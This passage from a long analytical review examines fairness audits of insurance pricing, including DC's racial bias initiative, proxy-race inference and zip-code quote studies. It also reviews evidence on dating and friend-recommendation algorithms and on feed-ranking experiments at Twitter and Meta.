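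DISB plans to look into the causes. According to DISB's *Unintentional Bias Claims Analysis*, it will ask the ten largest insurers for detailed claims from 2022 to 2024, including the time of day, the type of coverage, and whether the insurer denied the claim or investigated it for fraud. It will then compare the claims with city data on things like potholes, street lighting and speed cameras. (The plan describes the 2.38 ratio as the result after controlling for driver and vehicle characteristics, but the original report calculates it from simple averages.)

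### Which differences count as explained

DISB calls premiums racially equitable if the difference between groups is small enough after accounting for allowed factors. It set no threshold, so no insurer could pass or fail. It mentioned possible later rules, such as requiring action from insurers whose gap is above the median, or setting a limit that gets stricter every year. In its *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, DISB also promised not to let the results decide a particular rate filing and not to publish any company's data, so outsiders can't tell whether the $271 is typical of most insurers or comes from a few with very large gaps.

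DISB allowed a factor as a control if the factor had a "rational explanation," a term from a paper by the association of US insurance regulators. The term means a plausible story, easy for an ordinary customer to understand, about how the factor contributes to the risk of a loss, without requiring strict proof of a causal link. DISB also allowed factors that it didn't expect to correlate strongly with race, such as sex.

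Hard braking passes this test easily, but credit history is a harder case. An executive of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told Congress that its studies link credit scores directly to hard braking and acceleration. DISB replied that it would accept braking itself as an explanation, but that a proxy for braking should also have to pass a test weighing its usefulness against its correlation with race. This seems right, since insurers can now measure braking directly.

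The rational explanation test is weak because plausible explanations are easy to invent. For example, people who pay their bills late might also put off replacing worn brakes. Most customers would understand this explanation, but it could still be false. The test would also reject a factor that predicts claims very well if nobody knew why it did.

In January 2026 DISB proposed three "sieves" for deciding which factors to allow. According to Legal Aid DC (2026), which represents low-income residents, the first accepts factors with a rational explanation, and the second accepts certain factors that insurers have used historically. The remaining sieve is a balancing test. NAMIC (2026), a trade association of mutual insurers, describes it as a ratio:

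balancing score = what the factor adds to the prediction of risk ÷ how much of the racial gap it would explain

A factor scores well if it predicts claims without accounting for much of the gap. NAMIC objects that the score can depend on the order in which DISB tests the factors. Suppose that home ownership, tested first, adds 6 units of predictive power and explains $60 of the gap, for a score of 0.10. If DISB tests credit history first, the model already contains much of what home ownership could add, so home ownership might add only 2 units and explain $40, for a score of 0.05. With a pass mark of 0.08, home ownership would pass only if DISB tested it first. DISB could solve this by averaging over all possible orders, but NAMIC is right that DISB should define both parts of the ratio before requiring anyone to use it.

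Some of the disagreement is about what makes a price unfair. NAMIC holds that a price is unfair when it departs from risk, whatever the customer's race, and on that view no racial gap could justify dropping a factor that predicts claims. Legal Aid DC supports a balancing test but wants to remove the sieve for historical factors. It points out that redlining (denying services to whole neighborhoods because of their residents' race) also lasted for decades and produced plenty of data. It would require insurers to show that no other factor predicts about as well while discriminating less, and would ban several factors outright, including zip code, credit information, education and home ownership.

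### Inferring race from names and addresses

ORCAA used a method called Bayesian improved first name surname geocoding. It starts with the racial makeup of people with a given surname, and adjusts this for the first name and the address:

chance of a race ∝ share of that race among people with the surname × share of people of that race with the first name × share of people of that race who live in the area

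Suppose there are only two groups, and half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. The first name belongs to 2 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 White people. The area is home to 3 in 100,000 Black people and 1 in 100,000 White people. The Black score is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 and the White score is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, so the chance that this person is Black is 3/3.5, or about 86%. ORCAA gave each customer the most likely label, so it would count everyone with this name and area as Black, although about one in seven would be White.

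Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked the method on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. Of the voters it labeled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. It also labeled 32% of self-described Black voters as White.

Errors like these mix the groups. Suppose Black drivers pay $1,000 on average and White drivers $700. If 26% of the drivers labeled Black are White, and 11% of those labeled White are Black, the measured averages are $922 and $733. The measured gap is then $189 instead of $300.

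But the errors aren't random, because the method relies partly on addresses. It is more likely to label a White person Black if that person lives in a mostly Black area. If insurers charge everyone in that area more, the White people mislabeled as Black tend to pay higher premiums than other White people, which widens the measured gap.

Xin and colleagues found both effects. They assigned each voter the average premium quoted for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same zip code. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Mixing alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it was $3.42. The gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters shrank slightly. After controls for age, sex and neighborhood conditions, inferred race still overstated the gap for Black voters, which was $2.27 with inferred race and $1.74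 with self-reported race.

These premiums vary by zip code, which makes address-based errors in labeling race especially harmful. Washington's car insurers can't charge by territory, so mixing the two groups through mislabeling may matter more there. If it does, the true gap between Black and White drivers is larger than $326. The true difference in losses would also be larger, because mislabeling mixes the two groups' claims too. Better data on race could therefore strengthen both the advocates' case and the insurers'.

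Xin and colleagues recommend treating audits that rely on inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold customers' self-reported race and run the tests without showing that data to insurers.

### One driver in 923 Illinois zip codes

Auditors who collect quotes usually compare neighborhoods so that they don't have to guess anyone's race. In 2017, ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared car insurance premiums with insurers' payouts in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. They found that some insurers charged on average 30% more in mostly minority zip codes than in whiter ones with similar accident costs.

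Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, returned to the Illinois data, which contain the prices 34 insurers would charge an invented customer for liability cover in 923 zip codes. She is a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents are not White, she would pay $482 on average, compared with $356 elsewhere. That is 35% more, although claims costs per insured vehicle are only 12% higher there, according to state figures.

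Huang and Hooker tested each insurer for conditional demographic parity, with the state's claims costs and a Chicago indicator as the accepted factors. Their main concern was how to calculate the standard error, which measures how far an estimate would typically move if someone repeated the study. The ordinary formula assumes that each observation contains random noise, as when a scale gives slightly different readings for the same parcel. But pricing software gives the teacher the same price at the same address every time, so any gap between the regression's prediction and the actual price comes from something systematic that the regression left out, such as the insurer's map of territories. Only the choice of zip codes would change in a repeat study.

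The ordinary formula also assumes that these misses are equally large everywhere. Suppose an auditor compares 900 White zip codes with 100 minority ones, and the regression typically misses by $20 in the White ones and $60 in the minority ones. The correct standard error for the gap keeps the two groups separate:

√(20²/900 + 60²/100) = $6.04

The ordinary formula uses one average for all 1,000 zip codes and gives $2.83, so the estimate looks more than twice as precise as it is. If the $20 and the $60 changed places, the ordinary formula would give $6.04 and the correct answer would be $2.83. Because the error can go either way, an auditor can't fix it by always adding a margin. In the Illinois data, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones. Even the corrected errors may be too small, because the theory assumes a random sample, while neighboring zip codes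 may share a pricing territory.

The second change reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, the starting assumption is that there is no gap, and it is rejected only if there is enough evidence of one. Such a test will flag a trivial gap if there is enough data and miss a large one if there is too little. Huang and Hooker instead use an equivalence test, a method from drug regulation that companies use to show that two medicines work alike. Here the starting assumption is that the gap is too large. An insurer passes if the whole range of plausible values for the gap lies within a tolerance, and fails if the whole range lies outside it. If the range crosses the limit, the verdict is "insufficient information." The table shows four invented results with a tolerance of $18.51.

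| Estimated gap (plausible range) | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| $5 ($3 to $7) | Significant gap | Pass |
| $15 ($5 to $25) | Significant gap | Insufficient information |
| $40 (−$10 to $90) | No significant gap | Insufficient information |
| $40 ($30 to $50) | Significant gap | Fail |

All 34 insurers failed under the new method. After the controls, the teacher would pay $34 to $158 more a year in a minority zip code, depending on the company. The ordinary test would also have found a significant gap for every insurer.

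The choice of tolerance had a larger effect on the results. To pass, an insurer had to meet two limits that Huang and Hooker took from existing rules and guidance: a gap of no more than 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers exceeded the first limit. On the ratio alone, half of them (17) would have passed, 9 would have failed and 8 would have had too little information for a verdict. Several of the companies belong to the same group, so the 34 results are not all independent. The two State Farm companies, for example, have the same gap of $92.

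Huang and Hooker also tested for proxy discrimination by running each regression with and without the indicator for minority zip codes. If the coefficient on the risk measure shrinks when the indicator comes in, the risk measure had been absorbing some of the racial difference. They flagged an insurer if the shift was statistically significant and larger than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves. The usual formula treats the two regressions as independent, but both use the same prices, so most of the uncertainty cancels out. Correcting for this made the standard errors 92% smaller on average. None of the shifts was significant under the usual formula, while all 34 were significant under the corrected one, and 16 of them were also larger than 10%. (The paper mentions 17 insurers in two places, but its company-by-company results give 34 and 16.)

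The 16 flags are weaker evidence than they may seem. The risk measure is the state's figure, and the data don't show that insurers use it to set prices. The shift also adds little to the first test. When a variable is added to a regression, the change in another coefficient equals the new variable's coefficient times a number that depends only on how the variables overlap. All 34 insurers have the same zip codes and controls, and the published results imply that this number is about 0.09 for each of them. Each shift is therefore the insurer's racial price gap, in logarithms, times 0.09. Whether the shift exceeds 10% depends on how closely the insurer's prices follow the state's risk measure. For example, USAA Casualty is flagged with a gap of $35, while State Farm is not flagged with a gap of $92.

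The data have other limits, most of which Huang and Hooker acknowledge. The results cover one driver with excellent credit, and premiums may follow a different pattern for people with poor credit or past accidents. The zip codes show the makeup of neighborhoods, not the race of customers. The most serious dispute is over the risk measure, which averages claims across all insurers from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes date from 2017. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, objected that such an average poorly predicts any one company's losses. This could matter a lot, because if minority areas are riskier and the measure captures risk only roughly, the regression corrects for too little of the difference and counts the rest as part of the racial gap. Huang and Hooker present their results as an illustration of the method rather than a final judgment of any insurer.

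### Premiums for homeowners

The largest recent audit of quotes is *Redlined*, a study of home insurance by Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues (2026) for the Consumer Federation of America. They bought 216,151 test quotes covering 32,978 zip codes, nearly every residential one in the United States. The quotes come from about six of the largest insurers in each state. All are for the same 20-year-old house, which would cost $350,000 to rebuild, and an owner with an average credit score. The study classifies each zip code as White, Black or Hispanic by its largest group, even if that group is less than half of the households.

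The average premium was $3,184 in White zip codes, $3,684 in Black ones and $4,134 in Hispanic ones. Cornelissen and colleagues then added controls in three steps:

| Controls | Black zip codes compared with White | Hispanic zip codes compared with White |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% higher | 30% higher |
| State | 12% higher | 9% higher |
| State and weather risk | 15% higher | 14% higher |
| All of these, plus age and density of housing, and frequency and size of claims | 10% higher | 11% higher |

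Most of the Hispanic gap disappears when zip codes are compared within states, because many Hispanic zip codes are in Florida and Texas, where insurance is expensive everywhere. With all the controls, a gap of $318 a year remains for Black areas and $350 for Hispanic areas.

Here too, the result depends on how well the controls measure risk. The weather measure is a dollar total for each census tract, not for each house, so it partly reflects how much property a tract contains. The claims data, which were collected federally, lack figures for 23% of the zip codes, so the researchers estimated the missing figures statistically. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges in its technical appendix that the method doesn't prove that a neighborhood's racial makeup causes higher premiums.

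The appendix also has figures for a rough check. Multiplying the average frequency of claims by their average size gives losses of about $1,280 per policy in Black zip codes and $1,040 in White ones, a difference of 23%. Premiums differ by 16%, so Black areas have higher premiums but even higher losses, as in the District's car insurance records. In Hispanic areas, losses are only about 3% higher than in White areas, while premiums are 30% higher. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the premiums are for a standard house but the claims are for the houses people actually own, and five years of claims may not reflect the long-term risk of hurricanes. Still, they suggest that the two premium gaps have different causes, even though the adjusted gaps of 10% and 11% are almost equal.

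The gaps also vary widely by state. Without controls for local risk, premiums in Black areas are 74% higher than in White areas in Michigan, 32% lower in North Carolina, and the same in the District of Columbia. These quotes all assume the same credit score, so they leave out any gap that arises because Black and Hispanic homeowners have lower scores on average. Cornelissen and colleagues therefore think the true national gap is probably larger than their estimate.

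The researchers want insurers to publish data on individual policies every year, as mortgage lenders have had to do for loans since 1975. Outsiders could then compare premiums with claims without relying on a standard house or a regulator's willingness to investigate. The federal government removed the existing claims figures from its website in 2025, and the researchers could use them only because the Consumer Federation of America had saved a copy.

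## Field data and experiments on friend and partner recommendations

Auditors can compare an insurance premium with the cost of a customer's claims, but they have no such benchmark for a suggested friend or partner. Researchers have instead studied whether people open the profile, send a message, match, change jobs or marry after a recommendation. Most of this work observes people who chose how to use a service. In a few cases, the company randomly showed similar people different suggestions, which gives much better evidence about the algorithm.

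### Popular users on a South Korean dating platform

In *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023), Çeldir and two coauthors studied about 240,000 users of a major South Korean dating platform. The dissertation describes fifteen months of data, but Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023), says three. Every day the platform showed each user two people, on cards with a photo, an age and an area. The user could open a card to read the full profile and then send a message, which the other person could accept or ignore. The platform charged for opening cards and sending messages but not for accepting them, so it earned money even from approaches that were ignored.

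Users also rated the people they saw on a scale of 1 to 5, and Çeldir used each person's average rating as the measure of popularity. After controls for sex, age, region, religion, smoking, time on the platform and whether the person had a verified name, each extra point was associated with 64% more recommendations. This compounds, so a person rated 4 would be recommended about 2.7 times (1.64 × 1.64) as often as a similar person rated 2. Having a verified name was associated with only 27% more recommendations.

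This doesn't prove that the algorithm used the ratings. A model that learned whose cards people open would favor much the same users without using the ratings. Popular people may also use the app more, and the regression doesn't control for activity. Still, less popular users got fewer chances to be seen.

Whether this harms matching depends on how choosy popular people are. On this platform, popular women accepted 7.8% of the messages they received, compared with 13% for other women. The gap was smaller among men, at 39% and 45%. In Çeldir's mathematical model, a user sends a message only if

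chance of acceptance × value of the match ≥ value of other options + cost of the message

Suppose the right-hand side is 0.3. A popular candidate worth 1.4 who accepts one message in five scores 0.28, so the user doesn't write. A less popular candidate worth 0.9 who accepts half of all messages scores 0.45, so the user writes to that person. If the popular candidate accepted two messages in five, the score would be 0.56 and the user would write to both. Popular people therefore bring in messages and matches until they become "out of reach," a phrase from the published version, *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*. Congestion also matters, because people who receive many messages accept a smaller share of them.

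Çeldir then trained a model to predict how any two users would respond to each other and simulated the platform under three rules. The table shows the results for recommending women to men. "Popular" means an above-average rating, which 45% of the women had.

| What the platform tries to do | Popular women among those shown | Messages from men | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize revenue | 69% | 561,462 | 81,295 |
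| Maximize matches | 52% | 453,686 | 111,845 |
| Pick women at random | 45% | 242,881 | 35,887 |

The revenue rule produced 24% more messages than the match rule but 27% fewer matches. When the platform recommended men to women, the two rules produced almost the same number of matches (44,793 and 45,443), and both recommended mostly popular men. The conflict between revenue and matches was therefore serious only on the side where popular users were much choosier than everyone else.

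Carnegie Mellon University reports that unbiased recommendations tend to lower both revenue and matches. In the simulation, however, "unbiased" means random, so the recommendations use neither popularity nor the model's predictions of who would like whom. The large drop in matches in the last row is therefore weak evidence of how much fairness itself reduces matches. A better test would keep the personal predictions and spread attention more evenly, as more recent work has done.

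In the model, a young platform gains from making good matches because its reputation attracts new users, while a mature one has more reason to favor revenue. Çeldir did not test this theoretical result against the history of any real platform.

### Dating apps and intermarriage in the United States

*The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, examines whether dating apps have changed who marries whom. It uses census survey records of 766,074 Americans who married between 2008 and 2018, 87.7% of whom had a spouse of the same race. It also estimates how often people in each state searched Google for the names of eleven dating services each year.

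The method compares changes between states. If searches for Tinder rise faster in one state than in another, and same-race marriages then fall further in the first state, the method attributes the extra fall to Tinder. This is valid only if the two states would otherwise have changed in parallel. Hwang and colleagues therefore controlled for each state's population, racial attitudes and long-term trend, among other things. They found clear or fairly clear effects on same-race marriage for four services:

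| Service | Change in same-race marriages when searches rise by one standard deviation | Race filter in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | −0.9 percentage points | None |
| eHarmony | −0.4 points | Paid version |
| Match.com | +0.5 points | Paid version |
| Zoosk | +0.5 points | Yes |

(A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, here across all states and years.) The pattern was weaker for education, where only Coffee Meets Bagel had a clear effect, reducing marriages between people with the same level of education by 0.4 points.

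Hwang and colleagues point out that 0.9 points is nearly 30% of the total fall in same-race marriages over the period, about 3 points. But the 0.9 is the effect of one standard deviation of search interest, not of Tinder's whole growth. The estimate is also less certain than the comparison suggests, because it is statistically significant at the 5% level when Tinder is the only service in the regression, but only at the 10% level when all eleven are included. With eleven services and two outcomes, about one of the 22 estimates would pass the 5% test by chance even if no service had any effect.

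Other checks give the Tinder result some support. Before Tinder's full launch in 2013, same-race marriage was changing similarly in the states where the app later became most popular and in other states. A narrower analysis of the years around the launch also gave an estimate of 0.9 points.

None of this isolates the effect of an algorithm. Searches for "Tinder" reflect the app's advertising, its large and varied membership, its lack of a race filter and its ranking of profiles. Someone who meets hundreds of strangers might be more likely to marry a person of another race even if the app chose the strangers at random. Filters may explain part of the pattern in the table, but eHarmony offers a race filter and was still associated with fewer same-race marriages. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the kinds of people each service attracts and how it matches them also play a part.

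To learn more about individual choices, they surveyed 1,986 Black and White Americans in early 2022 and asked about every serious relationship the respondents had been in. For 402 people with at least two such relationships, the researchers could compare partners the same person had met online and offline. This comparison removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as openness to dating across racial lines.

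In more densely populated states, respondents who met their partners online were about 9 percentage points less likely to have a partner of the same race, though this too was significant only at the 10% level. The difference disappeared for people with strong same-race preferences. In less densely populated states, meeting online made no clear difference overall, but it did for people who had used a race filter. Their chance of having a same-race partner rose by about 33 percentage points more when they met online than it did for people who hadn't used one. Most of this gap came from filter users who strongly preferred their own race.

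These results suggest that race filters give users what they ask for, at least where partners of the same race are hard to find offline. That is alignment with the user's stated preference, whether or not the filter should be offered. But the evidence is thin. The estimates for less populated states come from only 195 people, and respondents reported whether they had ever used a race filter, not whether they had used it to find a particular partner.

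In the survey, relationships that began online broke up at about the same rate as others. Meeting online was associated with an estimated 5% fewer breakups, but the margin of error runs from roughly 30% fewer to 30% more, so an important difference in either direction remains possible. In the census data, Hwang and colleagues found little sign that dating apps changed overall marriage or divorce rates. They cite another 2026 study, by Jung and Lusher, that also used Google searches for Tinder but found more divorces and separations, so the effect on how long couples stay together is still in dispute.

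### LinkedIn's experiments with weak ties

An experiment can separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of meeting more people. The largest experiments on friend suggestions come from LinkedIn, whose "People You May Know" feature proposes new contacts. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) analyzed experiments on more than 20 million members over five years. LinkedIn randomly assigned members to versions of the feature that suggested either more close contacts or more distant ones. During that time the members made about two billion new connections and started about 600,000 new jobs.

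The researchers wanted to test the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument that acquaintances, or weak ties, help people find jobs more than close friends do. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear about the same openings, while acquaintances hear about others. This is hard to test by observation because ambitious people may both have many acquaintances and change jobs often. Random assignment solves this problem because a member's ambition doesn't affect which version of the feature they receive. The researchers could therefore use it to estimate how much an added tie of a given strength changed the chance of moving to a new job.

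Weaker ties led to more job moves, but the pattern depended on how the researchers measured strength. When they measured it by the number of shared contacts, moderately weak ties helped most. The benefit peaked at around ten shared contacts and was smaller with fewer, perhaps because near-strangers have little reason to help. When they measured strength by how often two members interacted, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties helped more in highly digital industries, while strong ties helped more in less digital ones.

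Software that ranks friend suggestions by shared contacts puts a person with fifty above a person with ten, and the member is probably more likely to know and accept the first. If the aim is to help members find work, the second may be the better suggestion. A company that measured only accepted invitations could not detect this.

Job moves are also an incomplete measure. They don't show whether the new job paid more or suited the person better. And if a member gets a job through a new contact, another applicant may miss out on it. Comparing members who received different suggestions cannot show how many of the 600,000 jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else.

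LinkedIn didn't tell members they were in an experiment. When the New York Times reported on the study, the company said it had acted consistently with its user agreement and privacy policy. Few members would have expected the agreement to cover a test that could affect their careers. But LinkedIn had to use some version of the feature, and before the experiments nobody knew which version was better for members.

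### OkCupid's false match scores

That defense is harder to apply to an earlier experiment by the dating site OkCupid. OkCupid asked its users questions about themselves and their ideal partners, and showed each pair a match percentage based on the answers. In July 2014 its cofounder Christian Rudder revealed in a blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, that the site had told some pairs with a 30% match that they were a 90% match.

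Users sent more first messages to people the site falsely called good matches, and the conversations went further too. OkCupid counted an exchange of four messages as a real conversation. Among pairs with a true score of 30%, about 10% of first messages led to a real conversation when the site showed the true score, and about 17% did when it showed 90%. For pairs whose true and displayed scores were both 90%, the figure was about 20%. Real compatibility seems to have helped, but much of the score's apparent success came from people believing it.

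A dating service therefore can't validate its predictions just by checking whether users get along with the people it recommends most strongly. Hinge's claim about dates with "Most Compatible" suggestions has this weakness. A fair test has to separate the accuracy of the prediction from the effect of what users are told.

Rudder defended the experiment by saying that every website constantly tests its users and that a company can't otherwise learn whether its ideas work. Critics replied that consent to ordinary product testing doesn't cover deception. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that OkCupid had broken a Maryland law that requires private companies to follow federal rules on research with human subjects, including informed consent and ethical review. OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards, but by then some had put time and hope into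 people the site considered poor matches.

The critics have the better case on the false scores. OkCupid could have shown some pairs their true score and others no score, which would have measured the power of suggestion without lying to anyone. That design would not have shown what happens when bad matches believe they are good ones, but a company hardly needs to know this to serve its users. LinkedIn's experiments raise a different concern, because they compared only plausible suggestions and told members nothing false.

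### Match scores, photographs and racial bias

A match score could also change who gets chosen. Showing scores would increase racial bias if people trust a high score more when it belongs to someone of a race they already favor. Ma and Gajos tested this on their simulated dating site. Some participants swiped through profiles with a score next to the name, while others saw the same profiles without one. The score showed how many of a profile's ten answers dealt with questions the participant cared about.

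Match scores made no detectable difference to bias between Black and White profiles. The estimated odds ratio was 1.03 (1 means no effect), with a plausible range from 0.78 to 1.37, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The comparison shows only that bias was present with or without the scores, although the paper's summary lists them among the design choices that led to biased decisions.

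The experiment also can't show that swiping itself increases bias. The layout that reduced bias put the photograph after the other information, and no group chose without seeing photographs. Most of the reduction in bias came from men. Among participants who said race didn't matter to them, men's average bias toward White profiles fell from 0.09 to 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1, while women's was zero under both layouts. Among participants who said race did matter, the average was 0.23 on the ordinary screens, and none of the redesigns clearly changed it.

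Showing the photograph last reduced bias and led to more likes for both Black and White profiles. The share of Black profiles that participants liked rose from 58% to 65%, and the share of White profiles rose from 62% to 66%. Likes increased in this test even though participants spent about a second longer on each profile, which a dating company might worry makes browsing less fun.

More than half of the participants had never used a dating site, and none could end up on a date. The 2022 survey by Hwang and colleagues covers real partners but, unlike the experiment, can't isolate the effect of a screen's design. Together, the two studies suggest that design most influences people without firm racial preferences, while people with such preferences act on them under any layout and use filters where they can.

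### Total matches and an even spread of attention

Tomita and Yokoyama provide a better test of fairness than Çeldir's random rule. They took records of likes and rejections from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform, estimated how much each person would like each of the others, and calculated the expected number of matches under different rules. All the rules in the table use these personal estimates.

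They measure unfairness by envy. Ana envies Beth if Ana would expect more matches by taking Beth's place on everyone's lists. With 200 people on each side, there are 79,600 possible cases of one person envying another of the same sex.

| Rule for making the lists | Expected matches | Cases of envy |
|---|---|---|
| Show users the people they would like most | 60.1 | 4,511 |
| Rank by the chance that both will like each other | 106.0 | 1,373 |
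| Maximize total matches | 111.4 | 765 |
| Maximize the product of users' expected matches | 90.4 | 45 |

If users' attention declines slowly as they move down a list, the last rule removes nearly all the envy but reduces the number of matches by 19%. The reduction is 21% if attention declines faster.

The first row is at least as important, because ranking people only by whom the user would like does worse on both measures than any other rule in the table. A service that ranks this way could improve both its matches and its fairness by taking the other person's interest into account. It would face a trade-off between the two only after making that change.

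A platform can also choose a point in between. Tomita and Yokoyama describe a setting, α, that runs from the product rule near 0 to the largest total number of matches at 1. They tested it on data from speed-dating events with about 550 participants, using a faster but approximate calculation. Moving from α = 1 to α = 0.2 lowered expected matches from 160.0 to 148.6 and reduced the cases of envy from 8,460 to 376. Using the product rule removed most of the remaining cases but lowered matches to 132.0.

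These figures underestimate the loss of matches, because the approximate calculation didn't find the largest possible number. A simpler method, which repeatedly pairs people up and puts each new partner next on their lists, reached 180.5 matches with 1,754 cases of envy. The setting of 0.2 produces 18% fewer matches than this method.

Recommendations that cause little envy can still leave people with unequal numbers of matches, because a platform can give everyone a fair chance to be seen but can't make others like them equally. On the Japanese data, the product rule made expected matches less unequal, but the remaining inequality was large. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone expects the same number of matches and near 1 when one person expects almost all of them, fell from 0.52 to 0.38 for one sex and from 0.60 to 0.48 for the other.

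All of these results come from simulations that treat the estimated preferences as correct and fixed. The researchers say a live test would be valuable. Users might write fewer messages if they saw fewer popular people, or more if they got more replies. A simulation with fixed preferences can't capture either response.

### What each outcome measures

The studies use different measures of success, and each is a reasonable proxy for something people value.

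| Outcome | Value it may stand for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a profile | Curiosity or attraction | Whether the user would want to meet the person |
| Sending a message | Willingness to make contact | Whether the other person welcomes it |
| Match or accepted invitation | Mutual interest | Whether the two ever talk or meet |
| New job | Opportunity and income | Pay, job satisfaction and the applicants who missed out |
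| Marriage | Commitment | Happiness, and people who don't want to marry |

The choice of measure can decide which algorithm looks best. In Çeldir's simulation, the revenue rule comes out ahead when success is measured by messages from men, but behind when it is measured by matches. Counting messages treats even those a woman doesn't want as successes, although she may find them a nuisance.

A marriage between people of different races is harder to interpret. Someone who wants society to be less divided would welcome a rise in such marriages, but the service may have failed a user who wanted a partner of the same race and didn't find one. Counting mixed marriages doesn't separate such users from those who had no racial preference and are glad to have met someone new. Hwang and colleagues could begin to separate them only because they asked people what they wanted.

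None of these results measure lasting happiness. The length of a relationship comes closest, but some couples stay together unhappily, and some short relationships are good. Friendship is even less well covered, since LinkedIn's researchers measured what contacts do for careers, not whether anyone felt less lonely. A service could ask people about their happiness and loneliness six months after they left, but it would have to find them, and those who replied might be unusually happy or angry.

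The people an algorithm rarely shows are also easy to overlook because they leave little data. Tomita and Yokoyama had to choose 400 users with relatively many interactions to get usable estimates, which probably excluded many of the people with the most reason to complain. An average number of matches per user would hide them too. A platform could at least use its own logs to count the active users it showed to almost nobody in the past month, without having to predict whom anyone would like.

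## Randomized experiments on news feeds

When Twitter began ranking posts with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This comparison group included nearly two million daily active accounts. As in LinkedIn's experiments, random assignment lets researchers attribute differences between the groups to the algorithm. Researchers can find the weight on a reply in published code, but they need an experiment like this to measure how a feed affects its readers.

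### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a study by a team that included Twitter staff, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given politician or party:

amplification = (share reached on the ranked feed ÷ share reached on the chronological feed) − 1

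If a party reaches 30% of people on the ranked feed and 20% on the chronological one, its amplification is 50%.

The researchers applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Germany, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Canada had the largest gap, with 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, while in Britain the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that such feeds favor the extremes.

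But for individual politicians, the researchers found no link between party and amplification. The two results are compatible because a party's reach also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each. On the chronological feed, every politician reaches 10 people in 100, and each party's two politicians reach different people, so each party reaches 20. On the ranked feed, every politician reaches 20 people, so all four have an amplification of 100%. If one party's politicians both reach the same 20 people on the ranked feed, that party still reaches 20 and has an amplification of 0%. If the other party's politicians reach different people, that party reaches 40 and has an amplification of 100%.

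The figures probably understate the effect of ranking. People in the comparison group followed users with ranked feeds and saw what those users retweeted, so ranking influenced their feeds too. The study measured only what people saw, not whether seeing more Conservative tweets changed anyone's mind.

### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics test how its feeds affected users' attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment, which moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Yet the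 researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in affective polarization, which is the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the opposing one.

Two related experiments also found no effect on attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much users saw from sources that shared their politics. In the other, Guess and colleagues reduced the number of reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* says in summary that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization."

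A dispute followed over which algorithm the researchers had tested. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes when comparing the ranked and chronological feeds. Bagchi and colleagues showed that the changes systematically reduced misinformation. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, Facebook made 63 such changes to the news feed in 2020, and the public doesn't know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did.

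Suppose, for example, that misinformation normally makes up 8% of the ranked feed, the emergency measures cut it to 4%, and the chronological feed contains 6%. An experiment during the emergency would show that ranking reduces users' exposure to misinformation, although in an ordinary month ranking increases it. The random assignment and the comparison between the two feeds running at the time would both be sound, but it would be a mistake to apply the result to the feed Facebook normally runs.

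This criticism weakens the findings on misinformation more than those on attitudes, since nobody has shown that the ordinary feed would have changed attitudes either. Courthouse News reported that Science, which published the original study, ran the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the researchers. Meta's control over the research is a further concern. The company said it could not restrict the findings, but according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, it was closely involved in shaping the questions, methods and design. Later researchers had good reason to look for ways to test feeds without a platform's help.

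### Switching ranking on and switching it off

Meta's experiment took a ranked feed away from participants who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching ranking off may reveal little about the effects of switching it on. They tested both changes using X's existing choice between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

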